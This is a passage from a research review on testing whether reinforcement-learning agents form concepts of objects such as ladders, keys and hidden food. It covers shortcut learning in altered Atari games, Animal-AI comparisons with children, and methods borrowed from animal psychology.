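If agents choose object A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the score differences are both about 1, so they should choose A over C about 88% of the time. The researchers calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When they left out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of cases. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that they had concepts of crosses or rings, because an agent drawn to whatever has the most red pixels would also be consistent.

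Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured other crosses over other red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured red things, and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black had the least influence of any trained feature, and the maze walls were also black.

This seems to contradict the yellow gem result, but the two experiments used different pictures, networks and colours. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the kind of image-processing network they used. The red diamond result shows that even within one experiment, whether the agent goes by shape or colour depends on which shape and which colour are tested against each other. An evaluator who finds that an agent recognises ladders by shape can't assume that it recognises ramps the same way.

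### How earlier training sets the preferences

The agents with two rounds of training kept some preferences from the first round. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that already sought a red object before training on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

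Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a few numbers instead of the 4.8 million in its network. Each colour and shape has a score, an object's value is the sum of its two scores, and a higher value makes the agent more likely to go there. Training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a target. If we ignore the possibility of confusing one feature with another, the change for each feature f of the rewarded object is approximately

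change in score of f = (target − object's current value) × k_f / (k_colour + k_shape)

where k is the strength with which the network learns a feature.

In an invented example, the target is 1.5, all scores start at 0, every shape has strength 2 and every colour has strength 1. Training on a red diamond starts with a shortfall of 1.5, and the shape receives two thirds of it.

| Training | Diamond | Red | Cross | Value of a red cross |
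|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

When the second round begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 1.0 remains to be learned, so the cross shape ends at 0.67 instead of 1.00, while red rises further. The score for diamonds does not fall. If we then offer the agent a green diamond and a green cross, with green scored at 0, it will choose the diamond about 58% of the time, even though it was most recently trained to find a cross. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference.

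The same pattern occurs in animal conditioning, where psychologists call it blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which explains blocking in a similar way.

The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all the agents, and training on one feature can raise or lower the score of another. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. These values are consistent with the observation that red outweighed the diamond shape but not the cross.

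Predicting an agent's choices from its training history is harder than predicting them from its other choices. For 298 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of cases when scored on all three outcomes, and in 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the second measure, a version that considered only the last round of training scored 71.7%, so earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the rounds scored 78.6%, so order matters much less overall than the worked example might suggest.

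Some evidence also suggests that adding up scores for colour and shape is too simple. Brown and Young fitted each agent's choices in two ways, first with a score for every feature and then with a score for every whole object. Scoring whole objects left about a quarter less error but used more than twice as many parameters. Some agents may have responded to particular combinations, such as a red cross, in a way that separate scores for red and cross don't explain.

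The main weakness is that each agent had only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed could reverse a preference, so the contrast between one red-cross agent and one red-diamond agent may be partly due to luck. The averages over many agents are more trustworthy. The experiments also cover only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

### Failing to recognise an object and failing to want it

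An agent may ignore an object because it hasn't recognised it, or because it has recognised it but its policy doesn't steer towards it. The agent's choices alone often don't show which explanation is right.

Some of the agents' apparent preference for colour when they chose the yellow gem over the red line could have been a failure to see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. When the researchers redrew the objects so that both were always visible, most agents still preferred the gem, so visibility wasn't the whole explanation.

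The low score for black in Brown and Young's mazes is ambiguous in the same way. Agents may have found black objects unattractive, or they may have had trouble telling them from the black walls. Repeating the test with white walls would help to show which explanation is right, if the agents could still navigate the mazes.

The key-collecting agents went out of their way to pick up keys and used them to open chests, so they could evidently tell both objects from the background. Their mistake was to keep collecting keys that had no further use. It is less clear whether the CoinRun agents recognised coins. They ran past the coin, and its presence made no clear difference to their value estimates. This could be because they didn't recognise coins or because they recognised them but were indifferent.

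Further training could provide some evidence of whether an agent recognises an object it ignores. If an agent that ignores coins learns to collect them much faster than one trained on the same levels without visible coins, it had probably already learned to recognise them. Agents that receive their goal as an input, like those in XLand, allow a more direct test, because the evaluator can set a goal that involves the object. If such an agent ignores a blue ladder while looking for a coin but walks up to it when the goal is "be near the ladder", it can recognise the ladder. If it then fails to climb when the coin is upstairs, the evaluator should check what it has learned about the ladder's use.

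## Removing cues and dangers from a familiar game

When an agent fails a harder version of a task, the cause is unclear. An agent that doesn't climb a ladder while monkeys attack it may not have learned what ladders are for, or it may have learned this but be too slow. Testing it on an easier version rules out the second explanation. If people do as well or better after a change and the agent does much worse, added difficulty can't be the cause.

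Failing an altered game is stronger evidence that an agent relies on a shortcut when the alteration makes the game easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent relying on a shortcut fails 90% of the time whether the alteration makes the game harder or easier. An agent that understands the game fails the harder version 50% of the time and the easier one 5% of the time. Failing the harder version then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 in favour of the shortcut explanation, while failing the easier version gives 0.90/0.05 = 18.

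### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down at opposite edges of the screen to knock a ball back and forth. The first player to reach 21 points wins. Researchers report the difference in points, so scores run from −21 to 21.

The computer opponent simply moves its paddle towards the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by copying the opponent's, using little information about the ball.

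The researchers found this with agents called SCoBots, which they had designed to be readable. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as distances and speeds, and uses those to choose an action. A small neural network learns the policy, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In the Pong tree they examined, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They suggest that the paddle was the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

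Ordinary deep networks have no such tree to inspect, so the researchers altered the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but still playing, and both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. In another, the opponent froze after returning the ball and moved again only once the agent had hit it. Everything stayed visible, but the opponent's position no longer helped the agent track the ball as it approached. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the frozen-opponent version. The agents' score fell from 18 to −15, compared with about −21 for random play.

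Importance maps had not revealed the problem, because they show which parts of an image affect an agent's decision but not how the agent uses them. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were playing properly.

Both altered games are playable. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' object list and trained them again, the new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) also trained PPO agents on the frozen-opponent version from the start, and these agents scored about 18. The same kind of network can therefore learn to play without the shortcut when the shortcut doesn't work during training.

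### People and agents on fifteen altered games

The frozen opponent is now part of HackAtari, a collection of altered games for the Atari 2600 console. Atari games are the most widely used tests in reinforcement learning, but their source code is proprietary, so HackAtari overwrites values such as a paddle's height in the console's memory during play. The collection contains more than 224 variations of about 33 games.

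Blüml and colleagues tested six learning algorithms on 17 of these games. Their full list has 32 variations, though they give the number as 30 in one place. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and had no training on the variations before the tests.

For the comparison with people, the researchers used 15 games and one variation of each. They again give differing numbers, reporting that 160 people completed the study but mentioning 134 elsewhere. They analysed 128 after excluding people who had technical problems or stopped playing, which leaves eight or nine people per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15.

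The table gives average scores before and after the change for people and for three of the algorithms.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: floating ice blocks stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
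| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze that isn't obviously easier. IMPALA was the least affected of the six algorithms, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

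One of those ten is doubtful. The researchers measure each loss after subtracting a random agent's score on the same version. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 on the original to 62 on the altered version, but the random agent's rose from 63 to 90. IMPALA was worse than random on both versions, and its change is ((62 − 90) − (45 − 63)) / 18, a loss of about 56%.

The human results have weaknesses too. Everyone played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. The sample instructions also describe the change ("All cars are stopped"), although the consent form calls the changes unknown, so people may have had help that the agents lacked. Most of the players were beginners, so their scores had little room to fall. In Breakout, where players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, people's scores rose from 8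 to 10 when the paddle and ball turned red, while PPO's fell from 391 to 4. The human result doesn't show that expert players would have kept a score of 391. Still, practice and instructions can't explain why agents did so much worse on games that had become easier.

### Kangaroo without the monkeys

In the game Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and has to climb ladders to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Other monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. HackAtari's "no danger" version removes the monkeys and coconuts, so nothing stops her from walking to each ladder and climbing it.

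The agents don't reach the joey. PPO's score dropped from 13,525 on the original game to 0 on the altered version, and IMPALA's dropped from 6,244 to 0. The best of the six algorithms on the altered version, a variant of DQN, dropped from 13,588 to 81. People's scores rose from 460 to 2,431.

The main reason is what the game rewards. In the first HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys in Kangaroo scored 4.5 times as much as rescuing the joey, and agents usually learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. These agents learned what the reward favoured, unlike those in CoinRun, where the reward was always for the coin but agents learned to pursue something else. The test then took away the Kangaroo agents' main source of points. The same may be true of Seaquest, a submarine game in which agents score mostly by shooting enemies.

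A score of 0 is also weak evidence about what the agents know about ladders, because climbing earns no points. An agent that climbed one ladder and stopped would score 0 too. Recording the highest floor each agent reaches and comparing it with random play would be more informative, as would starting a trained agent at the foot of a ladder with the joey just above.

PPO agents trained from the start on the safe version for 10 million frames still scored 0 on it, so unfamiliarity can't explain their failure. The likely cause is that an agent acting at random almost never climbs all the way to the joey, so it doesn't receive the reward it needs to learn. When the researchers started the kangaroo on a randomly chosen floor, agents did learn to reach the joey.

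SCoBots also reached the joey in every test after the researchers added a reward for progress towards it. Their code gave this reward for moving left on some floors, right on the others, and upwards. This nearly specifies the route, so the SCoBots could have succeeded without learning what ladders are for.

### When an easier game looks unfamiliar

A simplified game can still produce images unlike any in training. An agent's score may therefore drop because its image processing is fragile, even if it has learned the right things about the game. Several HackAtari results support this objection.

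In the clearest case, the boxer turned red and the agents lost all their advantage, although the rules and the opponent stayed the same. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. Blüml and colleagues say that people often don't notice shifts this small. Both results show that the agents' skill depended on the exact appearance of the screen, but neither suggests that the agents lacked a concept of punching or of a shield.

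The results for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, are more puzzling. The study stopped the cars in two ways, and the second seems, from its name, to have left them at the edge of the screen. The DQN variant that did best in Kangaroo scored about 0 on the first version and 40 on the second, while IMPALA scored 35 on the first and 11 on the second. Some agents may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which makes sense in the original game but leaves them waiting forever beside a stopped car.

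Object-based agents help test the objection. Blüml and colleagues compared six kinds, all trained with PPO. Some received simplified images with the objects set against a blank background, and others received the objects' positions and categories as numbers. Colour changes hardly affected most of them. When the boxer in Boxing turned red, five kept their scores and one dropped from 94 to 80, whereas ordinary PPO dropped from 99 to −1. The ordinary agent's failure was therefore mostly visual.

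Changes to the gameplay did hurt the object-based agents. All six scored 0 in Kangaroo without the monkeys and lost nearly all their points in Frostbite when the ice stopped moving. Trouble with colours or textures can't explain these results, so they answer the objection about fragile vision. They don't answer the broader objection that the agents had never met such a situation, because a network that had always received the positions of several monkeys now received none.

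SCoBots did best, with losses under 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Their decision trees use only a limited set of relations between objects, so irrelevant changes may have fewer ways to affect their decisions. The percentages compare each agent with its own original score, though, so they don't show which agent played the altered games best.

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, where they identified the cue, disabled it, and showed that agents could learn to play without it. The drop in Kangaroo is better explained by the reward, and the drop in Boxing by fragile vision. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing only the pictures in one test and only the rules in another. *JAXtari* (2026), a more recent set of modifiable Atari games, makes the first test easy because it can replace the original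 pictures with plain rectangles without affecting how the game works.

### What people already know about ladders and keys

People find Kangaroo easier without the monkeys partly because they already know about ladders. Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which players have to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The instructions didn't mention the goal. The researchers disguised different parts of the game, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same, and had 120 new people play each version.

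| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ladders drawn as fire and enemies as coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
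| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had evidently been using the picture of a key to work out what they had to do.

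Recognising ladders and keys helped, but more general expectations mattered more. Players lost the most time when they couldn't tell objects from background, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Without the second expectation, a player who has climbed one ladder can't infer that the next one can be climbed too. The 20-minute figure for the last version may be too low, because many people gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay. Many players said they could solve that version only by memorising it.

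The reinforcement-learning agent in the same study played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the undisguised small game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about four million actions. Most disguises made little difference to the agent because it had no knowledge of ladders or keys for them to hide. It slowed down only when every platform and ladder looked different, taking nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes similar-looking patches of an image the same way wherever they appear. This design gave the agent something like the human expectation that similar things behave alike.

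Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers drew a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around her. All 30 players assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

These results affect how to interpret the human scores in Kangaroo. People knew before their half hour of play that ladders lead upwards, and the instructions in Blüml and colleagues' study also told them the aim of the game. Their improvement shows that the safe version is easy for someone who already knows these things, not that people would have learned more about ladders than the agents did from the same experience. For a fairer comparison, people could practise Kangaroo with plain blocks in place of the pictures and no stated aim, earning most of their points by hitting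 certain blocks. If those blocks then disappeared, some players might also stay on the bottom floor.

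## Tests and controls taken from studies of animals and children

Researchers could have asked the people who played Kangaroo what they knew about ladders, but psychologists have to infer what animals and infants know from how they behave. An evaluator is in the same position with a trained agent and can borrow the psychologists' methods.

Clever Hans, the best-known cautionary case in animal research, was a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues that its owner gave without realising it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, urge AI researchers to learn from this case and from the opposite mistake of overlooking an ability that an animal has. Early studies concluded that dogs lack object permanence because they failed a task in which an experimenter moves a treat behind a screen in a container, leaves the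 treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Later research found that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the treat. Other tests suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

The traditional safeguard against overestimating an animal's mental abilities is Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, researchers shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would account for it. The canon doesn't prevent them from underestimating those abilities, so they also use control tasks, which require every skill in the test except the one in question. For example, if dogs also went to the container when the treat stayed in plain view, hiding the treat wouldn't explain their failure. Researchers also ask what an animal had learned before the test.

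### Köhler's chimpanzees and Epstein's pigeons

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described placing a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees, with a wooden crate a few metres away. They jumped for the banana in vain. Then one of them, after pacing for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, jumped from it and tore the banana down. Köhler took such sudden solutions as evidence of insight. But Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons* that little was known about what his chimpanzees had previously done with boxes.

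Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, repeated the problem with pigeons, whose relevant experience they could control. Pigeons don't normally push boxes or climb on them. The researchers taught some birds to push a box towards a green spot on the chamber wall and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They also left attempts to fly or jump at the banana unrewarded until the birds stopped trying. Other birds received only part of this training. In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere.

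| Training before the test | Birds | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | All solved it, three of them in under two minutes |
| Everything, but still inclined to jump and fly | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about seven |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Climbing, pecking and aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box aimlessly, though one happened to stop in the right place after 14 minutes |
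| Pecking, but no climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up, although the box was already below it |

The fully trained birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then suddenly began to push the box towards the banana. The researchers had never rewarded them for this, so the solution was new. Their explanation is that pushing the box under the banana produced a scene in which the birds had already learned to climb. The researchers were less sure why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, later reported a bird that combined four separately trained behaviours, opening a door to get the box before pushing it.

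This explanation doesn't rule out that the pigeons understood what the box was for. Cook and Fowler therefore trained pigeons to push two boxes, only one of which a pigeon could stand on. A bird that understood the problem should have pushed the box it could stand on. The birds pushed both boxes about equally and without clear direction, as one would expect if they were repeating trained behaviours.

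An agent's "spontaneous" use of a ladder could arise in the same way. Suppose training rewards an agent for carrying crates to marked spots and, in other episodes, for climbing fixed ladders to a coin. If the agent then carries a loose ladder to a ledge and climbs it on the first attempt, the combination is new, but each step may only be a response triggered by what the agent sees at that moment. To find out, an evaluator could leave out parts of the training, as Epstein and colleagues did. The evaluator could also reward the agent equally for carrying a normal ladder and one without rungs, then let it choose between them. The hide-and-seek seekers are a weaker case than the pigeons, because using ramps helped them win during training and so was itself rewarded.

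### Children and competition entries in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a simulated environment in which researchers can rebuild animal experiments for artificial agents. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a square arena 40 units across, in which the agent is one unit wide. The agent usually sees a camera image from its own viewpoint, and it can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls serve as food, touching a red zone ends the episode with a penalty, and the score usually falls as time passes. There are fixed walls, ramps and tunnels, and boxes and blocks that the agent can push. Some blocks are shaped like a U, L or J, so the agent can use them to move other objects even though it can't grasp anything.

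The main test battery has 300 tasks with three variants each, 900 in all, divided into ten levels. In 2019 developers entered agents in a competition on these tasks. The organisers showed the developers the objects in advance but kept the tasks secret, so the tests were new arrangements of familiar objects.

For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition entries, most of which used deep reinforcement learning. On average the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The table shows how often a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child, so 50% would mean the groups were evenly matched.

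| Level | Type of task | Agent outscores child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better of several visible rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Getting round or over fixed obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where unseen food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier tasks with altered colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the lights going out at times | 19% |
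| 8 | Finding food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Comparing larger numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Using boxes and blocks to get food | 25% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels. The 25% for tool use reflects the children's poor results more than any skill in the agents. Two of the tool tasks required the player to drag food out of a red zone with a hooked block. Human infants can pull food towards themselves on a string at about 42 weeks, yet these much older children mostly failed. Players couldn't see the whole hook at once, and because there was no "pull" action, they had to reverse or turn their backs on the food. Experience with joystick games also predicted the children's pattern of scores better than age did. If we wouldn't conclude from this failure that a nine-year-old doesn't understand pulling, we shouldn't conclude it about an agent either.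 The tasks were possible, though, since at least six children solved each one.

The competition winner, an agent called Trrrrr, shows why learning history matters. Its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps. This behaviour could easily look like knowledge of what ramps are for, but Trrrrr failed both of the level 3 ramp tasks that the runner-up, ironbar, solved. In a task with food hidden in a hole, it circled on a large ramp instead of searching. Voudouris and colleagues had no training details for most of the other entries so, like Köhler's critics, they could not check what had been learned beforehand.

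The comparison had other weaknesses. The children had twice as long for each task, could learn from one task to the next and may have had help at home. The agents received their own speed directly as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display.

### Newer agents on the 900 tasks

The 2025 paper by Voudouris and colleagues adds results for PPO and for Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict future states and rewards. Both agents trained for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then were tested on all 900 variants, including those they had trained on. Dreamer-v3 would still have placed only 25th among 64 entries, and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random. An agent following a few hand-written rules would have placed 27th.

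Dreamer did better than random action on only four levels, none of which tested hidden objects or tool use. The tool tasks include a version of the trap tube, in which pushing the wrong block knocks the food into a red zone, and a pulling task that can be solved only with a U-shaped block. These results don't show what longer training would achieve, and the final XLand agents trained for 8,000 times as many steps.

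In a simpler experiment, researchers tested whether agents could learn to press a button that released food. PPO didn't learn this when it started at random places in the arena. The researchers then used a method from animal training, starting the agents right in front of the button and gradually moving them back. With the same number of training steps, Dreamer did significantly better with this method, while PPO solved some layouts but still wasn't clearly better than chance. An agent's failure to use an object may therefore depend on the order of its training tasks.

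### Three tests of object permanence

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used tasks from O-PIAAGETS, a large battery of object-permanence tests built in Animal-AI. In the cup task, food falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent has to choose which ramp to climb and can't get out if it chooses wrongly. In the grid task, the agent watches from a high ramp as food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the third task, taken from an experiment with chicks, food rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and disappears behind a wall while the agent is held still. In some versions the lights go out while the food is still equally far from both sides, so the agent has to work out where it went.

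Each task has control versions with a similar layout, but the food stays visible because the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are shallow. There are also basic tasks such as climbing a ramp to food. Object counting in hide-and-seek had no such controls.

The researchers tested five PPO agents and five Dreamer agents, each trained on a different selection of tasks for between 2 and 10 million steps. They compared these agents with 30 children aged 4 to 7, several kinds of random agent and a hand-coded agent. The hand-coded agent approached food it could see, turned away from red zones and went round walls, but it had no memory. The agents faced 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 tested object permanence, while the children played 51. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with the control versions before the arrow and the object-permanence tests after it.

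| | Basic tasks | Cups | Grid | Chick task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 → 61 | 71 → 69 | 71 → 68 |
| Hand-coded agent | 99 | 42 → 11 | 58 → 4 | 68 → 49 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 → 7 | 9 → 3 | 7 → 3 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic tasks only | 80 | 4 → 2 | 44 → 4 | 13 → 7 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic tasks and all controls | 18 | 1 → 0 | 70 → 6 | 41 → 21 |
| Dreamer, trained on basic tasks, some controls and some tests | 11 | 6 → 7 | 21 → 6 | 27 → 25 |
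| PPO, trained on basic tasks only | 75 | 5 → 0 | 28 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks, all controls and some tests | 5 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 3 | 1 → 0 |

The children passed 74% of all tasks, the hand-coded agent 43% and the best learning agent 20%. The hand-coded agent's average was the closest to the children's, although it can't remember an object for even a moment. More than half of the agents' tasks kept the food visible, which raised its average. Its lack of memory shows in its pattern of errors, since its score on the grid task fell from 58% to 4% when the food went out of sight, while the children's results hardly changed.

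The Dreamer agent trained on all the controls matched the children on the grid controls but scored only 6% on the tests. Some of that drop may be due to unfamiliarity, because the agent had practised the controls and had never seen the tests. The Dreamer agent trained only on basic tasks is better evidence, because both the controls and the tests were new to it, and it still dropped from 44% to 4%. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that none of the agents showed robust object permanence.

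The hand-coded agent passed nearly half of the hidden-food tests in the chick task without any memory, so an agent has to do considerably better than that before object permanence becomes the best explanation. All of the learning agents scored below 26%.

An agent that simply remembers where it last saw the food and goes there could pass the cup and grid tasks without treating the food as still there, but it would fail when the lights went out before the food reached either side. An agent that looks behind the largest wall would pass many of the chick tasks but not the others. If an agent passes all three tasks, either rule is much less likely to explain its success.

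Comparing errors task by task can reveal more than comparing averages. Suppose an agent and a rule follower each pass 50 of 100 tests. If their successes were unrelated, they would get the same result on about 50 tests, with both passing about 25 and both failing about 25. If they get the same result on about 95, the agent is probably using something close to the rule. Some tasks are hard for everyone, though, so the most informative tests are those that the rule fails but an agent with object permanence should pass.

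The study trained only one agent for each combination of algorithm and training tasks, so differences between agents trained on different tasks could be due to chance. It also doesn't report whether the PPO agents had the memory needed to track hidden food.

### Poor steering or missing knowledge

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a subject knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Cacchione and Rakoczy (2017) explain that an infant may know a hidden object is there but fail to search for it because of the demands of moving and planning. An agent may likewise fail a test because it steers badly or can't see the food clearly.

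Control tasks give a rough way to separate these causes. If steering and vision work equally well in both versions of a task, then

success on tests ≈ success on controls × chance of tracking the hidden object

On the grid task, test success divided by control success was 98% for the children, 8% for the Dreamer agent trained on basic tasks and 7% for the hand-coded agent. The ratio was 38% for the random agents and 68% for the PPO agent with the most varied training, which could barely solve basic tasks. These last two figures mean almost nothing because the agents scored so low on both the tests and the controls. An agent's failures on the tests are weak evidence about object permanence unless it does well on the controls.

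Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, apply the same idea to many tasks at once. Leaving out terms for random noise and a preference for left or right, their model for simple food-finding tasks is

P(success) = σ(N − D) × σ(V − S)

Here N is the agent's navigation ability, D is the distance to the food (increased if the food starts behind or beside the agent), V is the agent's visual ability and S is higher for smaller food. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the differences N − D and V − S into probabilities. The model multiplies these probabilities because good steering is no use to an agent that can't see. If N is 2 more than D but V is 1 less than S, the chance of success is 0.88 × 0.27, or about 24%. An agent that finds large, distant food but misses small food nearby probably has a vision problem.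 For hidden food, the researchers add factors for memory and object permanence.

To check the method, one team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and a second team tried to infer these traits from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. The method worked well for agents that had object permanence but a specific weakness, such as poor navigation. It failed to detect "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with rules such as going to the food's last visible location. The second team also misjudged an agent designed to have object permanence only in cup tasks, concluding that it lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The other hidden-food tasks all included platforms, so failing them could reflect either problem.

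Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that current benchmarks can detect separate abilities, such as picking out objects in an image or recognising affordances, but not whether a system can combine them. An agent might find hidden food and climb a visible ladder, yet never fetch a ladder that it saw disappear behind a wall.

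### Where agents differ from animals

Psychologists rarely need to test whether an animal can walk to its food, because an animal that couldn't would not survive. Agents can lack such basic skills. In the 2024 study, all four learning agents whose training included object-permanence tests passed less than 11% of the basic tasks. An evaluator who reuses an animal experiment therefore can't assume that the agent can see, move and seek rewards.

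A task that is easy for a child may not be easy for an agent. In the 2022 comparison, the children's average scores fell fairly steadily from level 1 to level 10, but the agents' scores showed no significant trend. The agents also did much worse on a simple food-finding task when the arena had unusual colours, although the colours did not affect the solution.

Animals may also start with knowledge that an agent has to learn. In a preprint on object permanence, the psychologist Justin Wood and colleagues describe hatching chicks in darkness and controlling everything they saw afterwards. The chicks still showed object permanence, even when what they saw contradicted it. A network with random starting weights has no such knowledge, so if it passes a similar test, the ability must come from its training or from how its designers built it.

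Morgan's canon is also harder to apply to agents. With animals, the simpler explanation is often that the behaviour was learned by reward. A reinforcement-learning agent learns nearly everything that way, including anything it might understand about ladders, so learning by reward can't serve as the rival explanation. The evaluator has to propose a specific rule, such as "go to where the food was last visible", and find a situation in which following that rule fails.

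Agents are much better subjects than animals in one respect, because researchers can record everything an agent experiences and copy the agent before teaching it a new skill. An evaluator could train one agent to move around, make a hundred copies, and teach some to carry objects, some to climb and some to do both. Testing them all with the same loose ladder would repeat the pigeon experiment with far more subjects and without the differences in earlier experience that complicate research on animals.

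## Reading object concepts from a network's activations

An evaluator can also look inside an agent, which is much harder to do with an animal. Whenever an agent chooses an action, each unit in its network produces a number called its activation. If the agent keeps track of a ladder that has gone out of sight, some of these numbers should differ depending on whether the ladder is behind the wall. A probe is a small classifier trained to find such a difference.

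### Fitting and scoring a probe

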